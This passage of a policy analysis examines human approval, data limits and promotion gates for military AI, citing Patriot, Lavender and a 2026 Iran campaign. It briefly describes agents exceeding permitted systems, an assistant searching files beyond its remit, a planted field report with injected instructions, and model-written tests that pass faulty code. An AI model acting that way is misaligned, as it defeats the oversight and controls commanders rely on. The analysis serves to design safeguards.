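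The Board considered the automatic protocol suitable for heavy missile attacks, but Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in that time. If the software had misclassified one sortie in 4,000 as a missile, it would have labeled about ten aircraft as missiles, as well as the nine real ones. An operator who trusted every missile label would have been wrong about more than half of them.

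The Army acknowledged in a briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied".

Counts of the friendly-fire incidents vary. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft. *Machine Failing* counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, but in one of the three an American F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to him.

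The Board recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support it. *Machine Failing* doubts that even experienced operators could have reduced the risk much, because they had so little time and information for deciding whether to overrule the system. It puts more of the blame on how the Army and its contractor developed Patriot. Operational testing had shown that the system might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had corrected the fault or added it to operator training. The two views are compatible as long as more control means better evidence and a usable way to intervene, rather than just holding operators responsible for failures they can do little to prevent.

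Automation also had benefits. The Board judged Patriot's missile defense a substantial success because no Iraqi ballistic missile it engaged caused damage or loss of life. A five-minute review would have let those missiles land. Hawley's *Controlling armed robots* reports that the Army nevertheless later began to move slowly away from fully automatic operation.

### Lavender and the 20-second review

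The most cited example of hurried approval is Lavender, a system that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) summarizes an investigation by +972 Magazine, which reported that Lavender flagged about 37,000 people as suspected militants, that officers estimated its error rate at 10%, and that reviewers took about 20 seconds to decide whether to kill someone. The 10% is not a published test result. The Israeli military disputes parts of the reporting, but the paper does not specify which, so the 20-second figure may be contested.

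If both figures are right, the list contained about 3,700 people the system had wrongly flagged, and a reviewer had 20 seconds to recognize each one. That is long enough to read a name and a few details on a screen, but not to seek evidence from a source the system has not already used.

A shortage of reviewers would not fully explain the reported 20-second reviews. At that pace, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At five minutes each, ten people working eight hours a day could finish in 39 days. Five minutes would still be very little for a decision to kill, but a military could spend many times longer than 20 seconds on each name if it reviewed names as the list grew. If it waited until a person had been located and a strike was ready, the reviewer would be under pressure to decide at once.

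### The tempo of Operation Epic Fury

The 2026 US campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, raised the same concern on a larger scale. Stanley (2026), the Department of Defense's chief digital and AI officer, testified to Congress that the number of Maven users had grown fourfold and daily AI data consumption eightfold. He said this had cut the time needed to synchronize targeting in Central Command's region from weeks to hours. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that Admiral Brad Cooper, in the statement quoted earlier about humans making the final decisions, also said AI could turn processes that took hours or days into ones that take seconds. Both men described gains in speed, but neither gave the number of strikes or the time spent reviewing them.

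The strike and target counts come from commentary, and no official document with these counts has been found. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used the language model Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They cite Pentagon data for a total of 13,000 strikes over 38 days, and attribute a figure of 5,000 in a single day to Project Maven. The table shows how many reviewers would have to be working at all times if the counts are correct.

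| Reported tempo | Average per hour | Reviewers needed at five minutes each | Reviewers needed at one hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 42 | 4 | 42 |
| 13,000 strikes in 38 days | 14 | 2 | 15 |
| 5,000 targets in one day | 208 | 18 | 209 |

A large military could staff most of these, so the tempo alone doesn't show whether reviewers were rushed or careful. According to Kane and Chaudhry, US targeting doctrine calls for positive identification of the target, an estimate of collateral damage and a legal review before a commander approves a strike. The number of people who did this work during the campaign and the time they spent on each target are not public. An average also hides the busiest hours, when review is most likely to suffer.

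Kane and Chaudhry claim that nobody inside or outside the program can say how many of Maven's identifications were correct. Outsiders can't confirm what classified records contain, and they have no published accuracy figure for the campaign.

One strike hit an Iranian school and killed 156 people, 120 of them children. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the evidence so far points to wider failures in US targeting, including outdated intelligence and disconnected databases, rather than a discrete AI error. Those failures matter for human approval whether or not AI was involved, because a reviewer who checks a target against an outdated record will find no discrepancy.

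People also misidentify targets when no AI is involved. CNA (2018), a research organization that advises the US military, attributes about half of US-caused civilian casualties in Afghanistan to misidentification. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons. CNA concludes that requiring a human decision to fire will not eliminate the risk to civilians. A reviewer's ability to catch errors therefore has to be measured, as well as the system's accuracy.

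### Where approval belongs when an agent takes many steps

In 2026 the Department of War launched Agent Network, a set of tools that gives commanders target options. Its announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options "within seconds". The department says that Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

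A commander could approve every strike and still see only the end of a long process. By then, AI agents may have chosen which sources to search, which sightings to discard and which options to write up. Asking a person to approve every step would take too long. If an agent generates an option in seconds but takes 30 steps to do it, and each step takes a minute to check, approving that option takes half an hour.

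Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, suggest placing approval at the point where a proposed action would have side effects. Their design, for business software, lets an agent reason freely but puts a separate program between the agent and any tool that can change something. The program applies fixed rules and does not need a language model to decide. It denies prohibited actions, allows those that meet every requirement, and sends others to a person, including any that match no rule.

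In the earlier example of vehicles near a bridge, the field-report assistant could search old reports without asking. It would need approval to request a drone, and again to send a warning to nearby units. It should also need approval to enter its conclusions in a shared database, because another officer or agent may later read "enemy vehicles at the bridge" as an established fact.

Targeting needs one more checkpoint, because some judgments have no side effects themselves but shape every later step. Suppose an agent identifies a truck as a missile launcher. Other agents then work out which aircraft could reach it, what weapon to use and how many civilians are nearby. The commander sees a complete strike plan with precise figures, but the target may be an ordinary truck. A person should confirm the identification from the original imagery before the agents plan the strike, when rejecting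 it is still easy.

An officer can also approve a short plan if it has limits. The approval might allow two drone flights over a named road before 16:00 and require the assistant to ask again for anything else. The software has to count the total across requests, because an assistant limited to 500 liters of fuel per request could otherwise send ten requests for 500 liters each.

Limits on AI agents should sit in the systems that receive their requests. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, a defense intelligence security official said that many offices are deploying agents and that tracking each one's performance is a major challenge. The official, who is not directly affiliated with Agent Network, expected governing them all to be nearly impossible. If the drone unit's own software rejects any request without an officer's approval,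 it will block unapproved requests even from an agent that nobody knew about.

### The rule for AI-written code

Software development offers better conditions for human approval than a fast-moving battle. A proposed change to a program is fully specified, so the reviewer can see every line that would change and test it on a copy before anyone relies on it.

Since September 8, 2026, the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) has required a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to security- or safety-critical functionality. For example, if the field-report assistant's developers used AI to rewrite the function that blocks unapproved requests, the change would presumably need this approval.

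The instruction classes AI-generated code as "unverified input". All such code, including scripts and automated tests, must go through the same or similar review and security testing as human-written code. Reviewers must look explicitly for problems including vulnerabilities, logical errors and safety implications. Including automated tests is important because a model that writes a function with the wrong behavior can also write a test that checks for that behavior. The faulty code will then pass, so the result is not independent evidence that the code is correct.

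Developers remain fully accountable for code they generate with AI. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, interprets this to mean that they could be "on the hook" if things go badly. A reviewer therefore has a reason to refuse doubtful code, but also a reason to approve it when a manager has set a deadline.

The instruction requires a person to approve critical changes, but it does not require a reviewer other than the developer who prompted the AI. It also sets no minimum review time or maximum number of changes per reviewer, and defense organizations can request exceptions. The quality of the review therefore depends on how each organization applies the instruction, which is too new for published results.

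### Remedies and the evidence for them

No published military trial appears to have tested planted errors, second reviewers or rate limits at an approval gate. The case for these measures rests mainly on arithmetic and on Patriot's failures. Review tiers have some experimental support, but only from business software.

A rate limit prevents a system from submitting more proposals than its reviewers can examine. Ten reviewers who each need five minutes per proposal can handle 120 an hour. If the system produces 1,000 in that hour, the software submits 120 and the other 880 wait or expire, so the order of the queue becomes critical. Holding proposals back is tolerable for fixed targets such as buildings but not for incoming missiles, so for missile defense people have to set the limits before the attack. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft, which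 would have protected a crew like the Tornado's without relying on anyone's judgment in the final minute.

Review tiers give more time to the proposals that could do the most harm. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 hourly proposals are routine and get 20 seconds each, while the other 100 get 20 minutes. The headquarters then needs 39 reviewers, compared with 84 if every proposal gets five minutes, and the serious cases get four times as long. The weakness is that a system that mistakes a serious proposal for a routine one also sends it to the quickest review, so the system that writes the proposals should not assign their tiers.

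Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested their deny, review and allow tiers on 60,000 synthetic cases. The program reached the intended decision in 98.9% of them and never allowed an action it should have stopped or sent for review. But they had written both the cases and the program, and real requests are messier. In a separate set of 150 cases based on European regulations, two people judged each case without seeing the programs' answers. The rule-based programs were conservative and agreed with the people less closely than a language model did. A headquarters that adopts cautious rules should therefore expect some unnecessary reviews, which leave less time for the necessary ones.

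A second reviewer helps only by catching errors the first misses. If each independently catches half of the errors, the number of wrong proposals approved falls from 50 to 25, but the number of good proposals refused rises from 45 to about 88. If both reviewers look at the same screen and make the same mistakes, all 50 wrong proposals still pass. The second reviewer should have different evidence, such as a live link to air traffic control when the first has only the battery's radar. The second should also not know what the first decided, so both must review all 1,000 proposals, which doubles the staff. The Patriot commanders' second look had neither different evidence nor independence from the first decision, and their ambiguous order allowed the second shootdown.

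Planted errors, described earlier as a test of how officers treat advice, can also show how many wrong proposals reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 30 of 60, their true catch rate is probably between 37% and 63%. The planted errors should be copies of mistakes the system has made, because obvious ones would inflate the catch rate. Adding 50 of them to every 1,000 proposals would raise the staff needed for five-minute reviews from 84 to 88. If evaluators plant errors on live shifts, the software has to block them even when a reviewer approves. For air strikes, a fault in that software could turn a test into an attack, so evaluators should plant air-strike errors only in replays that match the pace and evidence of a working shift.

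## What does limiting the data control, and what does it leave open?

Data limits address the risk that the assistant will open a document it shouldn't. An officer who refuses a draft request stops that request, but can't undo the assistant's access to the document. The limits also reduce how much an enemy could learn from a leak or a stolen account.

### The data ladder

A headquarters can start the field-report assistant on data that would do little harm if it leaked and give it more sensitive data later. The table shows each step and its US impact level. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) describes these levels as the Defense Information Systems Agency's security grades for cloud systems.

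| Data | Impact level (IL) | What the assistant might read |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | None of its own | Invented field reports |
| Unclassified and public | IL2 | Published maps and weather forecasts |
| Controlled unclassified (not secret, but not for release) | IL4 or IL5 | Stock lists, maintenance records, casualties' names |
| Secret | IL6 | Unit positions and planned routes |
| Above secret | "IL7" | Reports from spies and intercepted messages |

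The numbering has gaps because the Department of Defense merged levels 1 and 3 into others. "IL7" is only a semi-official term, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

Synthetic reports are safe to share only if they are entirely invented. If a model wrote them by imitating secret reports, they may contain real place names or follow the course of a real operation. The assistant's own software also belongs on the ladder, because the Department of War's September 2026 instruction, discussed earlier, treats source code with a specific military application as controlled information.

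### What the assistant can read, keep and send

If the assistant runs on a secret network with no connection to the internet, it can't send a report to its vendor over that network, whatever anyone types into it. But separating the network doesn't control which of its users can see which documents. An officer with a secret clearance still needs a job-related reason, or "need to know", to see a particular secret document.

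Clearance-aware retrieval applies both tests. In ordinary retrieval, software searches a collection for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model. In clearance-aware retrieval, the software first checks who is asking, then searches only the documents that person may read. The check needs to come before the search because if the model receives everything, with an instruction to withhold some of it, a cleverly worded question may still draw out the secret.

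Suppose a supply officer asks why a road is closed, and the secret reason is that a reconnaissance team is hiding beside it. The search should skip the report that says so. It should also not display "one result withheld", because that would reveal that something secret is happening on the road.

The assistant's answers also need labels, normally the highest label among their sources. Suppose 2% of field reports contain a secret detail and each summary draws on 50 reports. The chance that at least one of the 50 is secret is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. Most summaries would then be labeled secret, and medics on an unclassified network couldn't read them. The headquarters could avoid this by producing a second summary from the unclassified reports alone.

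An assistant's memory can let information bypass the retrieval filter. If the assistant remembers a conversation with one officer about the reconnaissance team, it may use that information later to answer the supply officer. Each user therefore needs a separate memory, and the headquarters has to clear it when the user's need to know ends. Evaluators also need logs to score the assistant, but a log that copies every report and answer would itself be highly sensitive. It could instead record each report's number, the model version and the flag, without copying the text.

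Training is harder to control than memory because it changes the model itself. Once a model has absorbed a fact from thousands of documents, a filter that withholds documents can't withhold that fact, and engineers have no dependable way to remove it. The September instruction requires a contractual guarantee that AI services used for the department's proprietary software development won't share government data and prompts or use them to train public or "DoW-external" models.

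That wording allows the department to have its own models. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that the department has discussed letting companies train military versions of their models on surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. Companies would train a copy of the model in accredited data centers. The department would own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. According to myportal.gr's *Πεντάγωνο*, Aalok Mehta, director of the Wadhwani AI Center, warned that such a model could reveal a secret, such as an agent's name, to military users without the right clearance. Giving each clearance level its own model would reduce this risk but would require training and testing several models.

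Output checks are the last control before information leaves an enclave, a protected part of a network. They work best on fixed formats. If an evacuation request may contain only a map reference, a time and a number of casualties, software can reject anything else. Free text is much harder to check. Suppose the assistant sends 200 free-text messages a day to a less secure network, 2% of them contain something secret, and a filter catches 90% of those. About 12 messages containing secrets still get out every 30 days. If the filter also blocks 5% of the harmless messages, it delays about ten a day, and some of those may be urgent.

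### Harmless items that combine into a secret

All these controls depend on labels, and a correct label on every report doesn't protect what the reports reveal together. Suppose the assistant reads four unclassified reports in one week:

- An engineer unit asks how much weight a certain bridge can carry.
- A depot near the bridge requests fuel for 60 heavy trucks.
- Two surgical teams move to the next village.
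- Military police plan to close the approach road from 02:00 on Thursday.

None of the four senders gave away a secret, but together their reports suggest that a large force will cross the bridge early on Thursday. A patient enemy analyst could work this out from the reports, while the assistant could do it in seconds for anyone who asks what is unusual this week.

Checking combinations in advance is impractical because the day's 400 reports form 79,800 pairs and more than 10 million groups of three. Garrett Lee, who sells security software for Broadcom, gave a similar hypothetical example at a conference in November, reported in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. In his example, an AI system has properly protected data on maintenance, supplies, equipment and deployments. When someone asks which units will have readiness problems in the next 60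 days, the system produces a list of vulnerabilities that no single document contained.

A headquarters can test whether its unclassified reports reveal conclusions it wants to protect. Evaluators write down a few of these conclusions, such as the time and place of a planned crossing, and ask the assistant to work them out from unclassified reports alone. If it answers correctly, the reports reveal the crossing, which would be worth knowing even if the headquarters had no assistant. The headquarters can then restrict some of the reports, limit how many collections one account may search, or label such answers secret.

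Each of these remedies makes the assistant less useful, because it is useful for combining scattered reports. An officer looking for an enemy crossing wants it to make this kind of connection.

### GenAI.mil and the classified networks

The largest American deployment, GenAI.mil, is for unclassified work. The Department of Defense introduced it in December 2025 to offer commercial chatbots to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*).

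Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's enterprise generative AI portal on August 31, and that all three have cleared IL5, the highest level for sensitive unclassified data. The military version of ChatGPT supports document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. It went through months of security testing before deployment, according to Tucker (2026) in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*.

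Some defense users have used AI for more than chat. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said his team had built a "Spot Report Agent" for the White House's World Cup task force, according to MeriTalk. It cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. The agent's work is similar to that of the invented field-report assistant, but the time saved does not show how many reports were right.

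In May 2026, the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* named eight companies whose systems may run on classified networks at IL6 and IL7: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were already on contract and others were still settling details.

Amazon and Microsoft had long worked on classified systems, so it was unclear how much the agreements changed for them, according to an Associated Press story on Newsmax. The story also cites a person familiar with one company's agreement as saying it called for human oversight of missions in which the AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously. Officials gave little detail about how they would use the tools, Financial Express reports. The agreements therefore establish which companies may supply AI to these networks,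 but not whether a given system will advise, draft actions for approval or do something else.

The September instruction also bars staff from entering non-public information, including code, schematics and documentation, into a generative AI service unless the service resides on the department's own information systems and is approved for their use. Harper attributes the rule to officials' concern about leaks through commercial tools. The rule clearly covers a programmer who pastes the assistant's code into a public chatbot. It is less certain that it covers a duty officer who pastes in a field report, because it appears in a part of the instruction on software development, though other rules protect controlled and classified information. Approved services must also let designated authorities audit their use.

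Approval can go out of date when a vendor adds a feature. MeriTalk relays an account from Brandon Dixon, co-founder of a security company, about a hospitality firm. Its human resources staff uploaded sensitive records through WhatsApp after the app had added an AI assistant. Blocking unapproved apps would not help if a vendor adds AI to an app that staff already use.

### The Air Force's classification pilot

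Retrieval filters and output checks both rely on correctly labeled information. The Department of Defense now plans to use AI for some of that labeling too. On October 5, 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools that the Air Force developed for setting and managing classification levels.

The memo calls for a small-scale deployment to start within six months, according to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026). ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* gives the exact limit as 180 days, or April 3, 2027, and lists the secretary of the Air Force as responsible for the pilot. The under secretary for intelligence and security oversees it, and the chief information officer helps with cybersecurity and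 with expanding the system.

The memo says that current procedures produce incorrect classifications and trap data where other organizations can't use it. According to an Air Force notice to industry in August, hundreds of officials can make original classification decisions, meaning they decide for the first time that information needs protection. The notice says these officials use outdated programs, make many errors and often classify too much, and that the department has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. The Air Force had already sought help with such work in 2023, when it hired a company to build AI that tags documents with classification markings, according to The Defense Post's *Polysentry Receives US Air Force AI Data Management Contract* (2023), though no public link between that contract and ACME has been found.

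If the pilot succeeds, ACME is to become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for all the department's original classification decisions. This could mean that ACME would store the decisions officials make, so that everyone consults the same up-to-date list. It could also mean that ACME would propose or make the decisions, which the department has until now reserved for designated people. Under the second reading, software would have authority over what the whole department may read and share.

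Josh Wallin, who studies AI at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that automation could reduce human mislabeling and help information move faster, including to allies. He thought most information isn't sensitive enough for a mistake to be worrying. But he warned that AI might misclassify information faster than people do, and that an adversary might get that information from an ally with weaker cybersecurity. Declassifying more documents sooner could also let an adversary piece together a secret from harmless fragments, as in the bridge example. Wallin questioned how short the pilot seemed. The Pentagon did not immediately tell Lawrence which AI models it would use.

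ExecutiveGov reports that ACME will take on its larger role if the pilot "meets its goals", but no public statement of those goals has been found. On November 24, Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) described the department as rolling out the system, but no published results have been found.

Useful criteria would set separate limits for labels that are too low and labels that are too high. A label that is too high can delay a warning to an ally, but officials can correct it later, whereas one that is too low may expose a plan permanently. If the software worked through the whole paper backlog and labeled 0.1% of the pages too low, it would expose 140,000 pages. Officials might do worse, so the pilot should score them on the same pages. A panel of experienced human classifiers would have to decide the correct labels, because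 no later event shows what they were.

A wrong entry in the department's only shared reference could also affect every document that depends on it and every retrieval filter that uses those labels, whereas one official's misreading of a rule affects only that official's documents.

### Why instructions are not enough

A headquarters might tell its assistant to use only one brigade's reports while giving it an account that can open every brigade's. As with approval, the limit then depends on the model following an instruction. Lawrence notes that AI evaded human oversight in several high-profile incidents in the months before Feinberg's memo. In some of them, agents went beyond the systems and tasks their developers had permitted.

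An agent can do this without hostile intent. If the assistant can't find a casualty's unit in one brigade's files, it may search the next brigade's to finish the task. An instruction is only part of the text that affects the model's behavior. Field reports affect it too, so an enemy who can get a false report into the system can include instructions in it, such as an order to copy all unit positions into the next fuel request.

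If the assistant's account lacks permission to open the other brigade's files, the database blocks the search, regardless of what text the model has read. Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, guidance for the department's software teams, tells them to define what each agent may do before it does anything, and warns that the tool's default settings will otherwise determine this. The headquarters then has to turn that definition into permissions. The assistant needs its own account, passwords that expire, and a short list of places it can send data, and it must not be able to change any of these.

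Technical limits can also be set up wrongly, for example with a forgotten connection or a folder with the wrong permissions. Testers should try to make the assistant exceed its limits while the enclave contains only synthetic reports. If it reaches something it shouldn't, the headquarters has lost nothing and knows which gap to close.

### Why classified data calls for new tests

An assistant that leaks no data can still miss eight urgent reports out of 20. The months of security testing before ChatGPT joined GenAI.mil, and the authority to operate that a system needs on a government network, concern data leaks. The September instruction covers accuracy separately. Organizations must define measurable benchmarks for each AI-enabled capability, verify satisfactory results before deployment and keep monitoring them afterward. They choose the benchmarks themselves, within the department's policy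 and industry standards.

Results from tests on less sensitive data may not hold on more sensitive data. Secret reports may use code names, and an assistant that has never seen the name could misread "ORCHARD has two wounded" as a farm accident. The secret network may also run an older version of the model or connect it to different databases. A new shadow run on the secret network would show how much these differences matter. The run would need evaluators with the right clearances, who are scarcer, and outsiders would rarely be able to check their work.

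The planned training on classified data includes a similar step. According to The Decoder, the department intends to test first how well the models perform with unclassified material such as commercial satellite pictures. This is a sensible way to check whether the training method works, but it would provide little evidence of how well the resulting model reads an informant's report.

Clearance-aware retrieval complicates evaluation because the assistant can give different users different answers. An officer cleared to see unit positions might get a correct flag, while a colleague without that access gets none. Evaluators should score the assistant separately for each level of access. They can replay the same reports each time, so this takes extra computing time rather than extra weeks of data collection.

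A new model also needs new tests, even if the data stay the same. In September the department was about to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

### What restriction costs

Keeping data from an assistant can make its advice worse, sometimes dangerously. Suppose it can read vehicle sightings but not the secret positions of friendly special forces. It may flag a friendly patrol as the enemy, and an officer with the same limited access would have no reason to doubt the flag. More training on unclassified reports wouldn't correct this, because those reports don't contain the positions.

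A headquarters can measure how much extra data would help before granting it, by running copies of the assistant in shadow mode on the same reports, each with a different level of access. Suppose the copy with only unclassified data catches 12 of the day's 20 urgent reports, the copy that also has secret unit positions catches 16, and one that reads intercepted messages as well catches 17. With the positions, the assistant catches four more reports a day, which may well justify the risk of giving it access to them. Adding the intercepts catches only one more, and a leak could reveal how the military obtained them. A commander might reasonably allow the positions and refuse the intercepts, or allow the intercepts only for reports of casualties.

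When the headquarters withholds data, officers need to know what kind is missing. A warning shown only beside the flagged patrol would give away the secret. If every screen carries the same notice that the assistant doesn't have all friendly positions, the notice reveals nothing about any one road and reminds officers to call someone who does.

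## Who decides that a system moves up or down a stage, and on what record?

A commander who lets the assistant read unit positions but not intercepts has made a gate decision, and so has an official who lets it show flags or draft requests. If a casualty report goes unanswered, an investigator should be able to find out a year later what authority the assistant had at the time, who granted it and why.

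### What a complete gate contains

The table specifies the six parts of a gate for moving the assistant from shadow to advisory mode. Neither the American test rules nor the published ladders described below contain all six.

| Part of the gate | Entry for the field-report assistant |
|---|---|
| Proposed authority | Version 2.3 may show urgent flags to trained duty officers, on reports from three named brigades. It may not send or edit anything. |
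| Evidence file | No misses in 299 urgent reports from 180 incidents; the false alarms per day; every disputed case; a list of untested conditions |
| Independent evaluator | A test officer from outside the headquarters, who chose the test reports and has no stake in the contract |
| Official who accepts the risk | The commander of the headquarters, by name |
| Expiry date | 90 days after signature, or the first change of model version if that comes sooner |
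| Conditions for demotion | Five misses in a week, a change in the report format, or any attempt to send a message |

The evaluator should be independent because builders have deadlines and know which reports their system handles well. Even without cheating, they may pass a bad system by tuning it on the same reports that later serve as the test, or by deciding after each miss that the report was not really urgent. The evaluator's findings should reach the deciding official unedited, along with anything the builder disputes.

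The official who accepts the risk needs the power to refuse and should answer for the consequences if the assistant fails. For flags, that official could be the commander whose officers will read them. Drafted requests also use up other units' aircraft, so the head of the drone unit should agree before the assistant starts drafting drone requests. An official may have good reason to promote a system against the evaluator's advice, such as an attack expected within days, and should then record that reason in the file.

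An expiry date ends the assistant's authority unless somebody reviews the evidence again, so the assistant doesn't keep that authority just because nobody has found time to withdraw it. The software should enforce the date by removing the flags from officers' screens on day 91. It should also warn the commander weeks ahead, because a forgotten renewal could remove useful flags on a busy night.

Only the named official should be able to move the assistant up a stage, but any duty officer should be able to switch it off. Maven's operators, for example, switched off an algorithm when its accuracy dropped.

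### Two published ladders

Two groups of researchers proposed ladders in 2026, both for civilian organizations.

| | De La Cruz and colleagues | Mohsenzadegan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What moves up | An AI assistant that writes database searches for network-security analysts | A rule-checking program placed between an agent and its tools |
| Steps | Offline review, controlled proof of concept, "shadow-mode" pilot, controlled production, coding agents that propose changes | Observe, shadow, selective enforcement, broad enforcement |
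| Who decides | An engineering review board, with an executive sponsor approving production | Not specified |
| Numerical pass marks | For offline tests only | None |
| Way back down | Stop conditions and a rollback procedure | Not specified |

The staged plan from De La Cruz and colleagues comes closer to defining a complete gate between stages. Before the pilot, the review board checks that the assistant's account is read-only, that analysts have been trained and that the success criteria are ready. Before controlled production, it requires the pilot's results, reports on cost and speed, complete audit logs and a written acceptance of the remaining risk. Excessive privileges, missing logs or an inability to roll back would stop the process.

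The paper's standards become vaguer as the assistant gains authority. In the offline tests, at least 95% of the assistant's searches must match the structure of the database, and it must block every unsafe request that evaluators plant. The pilot only has to show "workflow value", bounded cost and no way to bypass the rules. Its evidence includes notes on false positives but no count of misses, which the paper proposes measuring earlier, in a simulated attack.

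The proposal also lacks an independent evaluator. Detection engineers write the search templates and would own both the tests and the promotion decisions. The board and the sponsor provide a check on them, but would be judging evidence that the engineers had produced.

In the ladder from Mohsenzadegan and colleagues, the rule-checking program moves up the stages, rather than the agent it checks. In the observe stage, the program logs the agent's actions. In the shadow stage, it works out which actions it would have allowed, denied or sent to a person, and reviewers look at where its decisions differ from existing practice. It then starts enforcing rules for well-understood kinds of action, and later for more kinds.

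The checker blocks nothing during the observe and shadow stages, so the agent has the most freedom in these first stages. That is reasonable for a company whose agents already work under other controls. A headquarters that copied the sequence for a new agent would be letting it act unchecked while the checker was being tested. The headquarters would need to keep the agent itself in shadow mode, or have officers approve every action, until the checker was enforcing its rules.

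The researchers propose a check that would improve any gate. Before a new set of rules takes effect, engineers rerun a fixed collection of past cases and list every decision that would change to an approval, a denial or a referral for review. An official can then look at, say, 40 changed decisions instead of a summary of what the engineers meant to change. The researchers also recommend tracking how long requests wait and how many each reviewer has.

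Neither group has tested its sequence of stages. De La Cruz and colleagues describe their work as a design and an evaluation protocol, and leave claims about performance in service to later trials. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues did test the rule-checking program. When they removed its requirement for supporting evidence, it wrongly allowed 28.7% of cases instead of none. But they had written the cases so that evidence mattered, and the experiment covered single actions, not moves between stages. Nobody has compared an organization that promoted a system through either sequence with one that skipped the stages.

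### What American test rules supply

The most detailed American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), also known as Manual 5000.101. They cover AI systems that the department buys through its formal acquisition process. They supply two parts of a process for deciding when a system changes stage, both of which the published staged-deployment schemes handle poorly.

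For independent evidence, the manual separates the data that developers use for training and tuning from two kinds of test data. Developers and testers share one test set so that both measure the model in the same way, and testers keep a second set to themselves. This second set must share no cases with the other datasets, resemble real operations, and account for erroneous inputs and conditions absent from the training data. It should also grow over time. For the field-report assistant, evaluators might set aside two months of reports that the vendor never sees.

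The other is evidence about the people using the system. Testers have to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret what it does, including outside the conditions it was designed for. They also have to check whether users notice unexpected behavior and react in time to prevent harm. The field-report assistant could do badly here if its officers stopped reading unflagged reports.

The manual also provides for demotion, although it does not use the word. Programs must set criteria for new testing after fielding. Testers must support monitoring of the fielded system, with measures such as automatic alerts and the ability to return to "prior versions or safer modes" if it performs badly. The manual does not set a pass mark or an expiry date, so the deciding official must choose both.

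The field-report assistant would fall outside these rules because the manual excludes generative AI, which includes language models. It also excludes reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. The department intended to add both once test procedures matured, but in July 2026 the Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still showed the December 2024 edition with no changes. The exclusion is a little odd, since the manual's instructions to testers include planning for hallucinations, the fabricated statements language models are best known for. A headquarters could still follow the manual voluntarily, and withholding test reports from the vendor works just as well for a language model.

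The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook on developmental testing has a similar gap, since it leaves the particular problems of testing generative AI to later editions. It is guidance for government test teams, so it does not bind a program as the manual does. Its most useful point for a gate decision is that frequent changes to a system's configuration make it hard to generalize from any one test. This is a good reason to approve a named version of a product rather than the product as a whole.

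The guidebook also presents the Chief Digital and AI Office's frameworks for test strategies. The office leads AI policy in the department. The frameworks divide testing into four areas: the model, its integration with other systems, its integration with people, and its operational use. This helps an official see what is missing from an evidence file. For example, a vendor's benchmark scores cover only the model. Someone still has to decide how good the results must be in each area.

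Testing does not necessarily continue for as long as a system is in use. *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, a web page from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), says that programs do not stay under the office's oversight forever. They do stay if updates will make "substantive" changes to what they can do or if the threat changes. A language model that gets a new version every month might qualify for continued oversight each time or never, depending on what counts as "substantive".

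Practice appears to lag behind the guidance. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anybody would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so those officials may not have planned that far ahead, and ten projects are too few to represent all 300. But without monitoring, nobody would know when a system met the conditions for demotion, so those conditions would have no effect.

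The GAO took its review criteria from a 2021 memo that lists six tenets for responsible AI, including real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the memo is not a department instruction. Four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the memo.

### Authority to operate is a different decision

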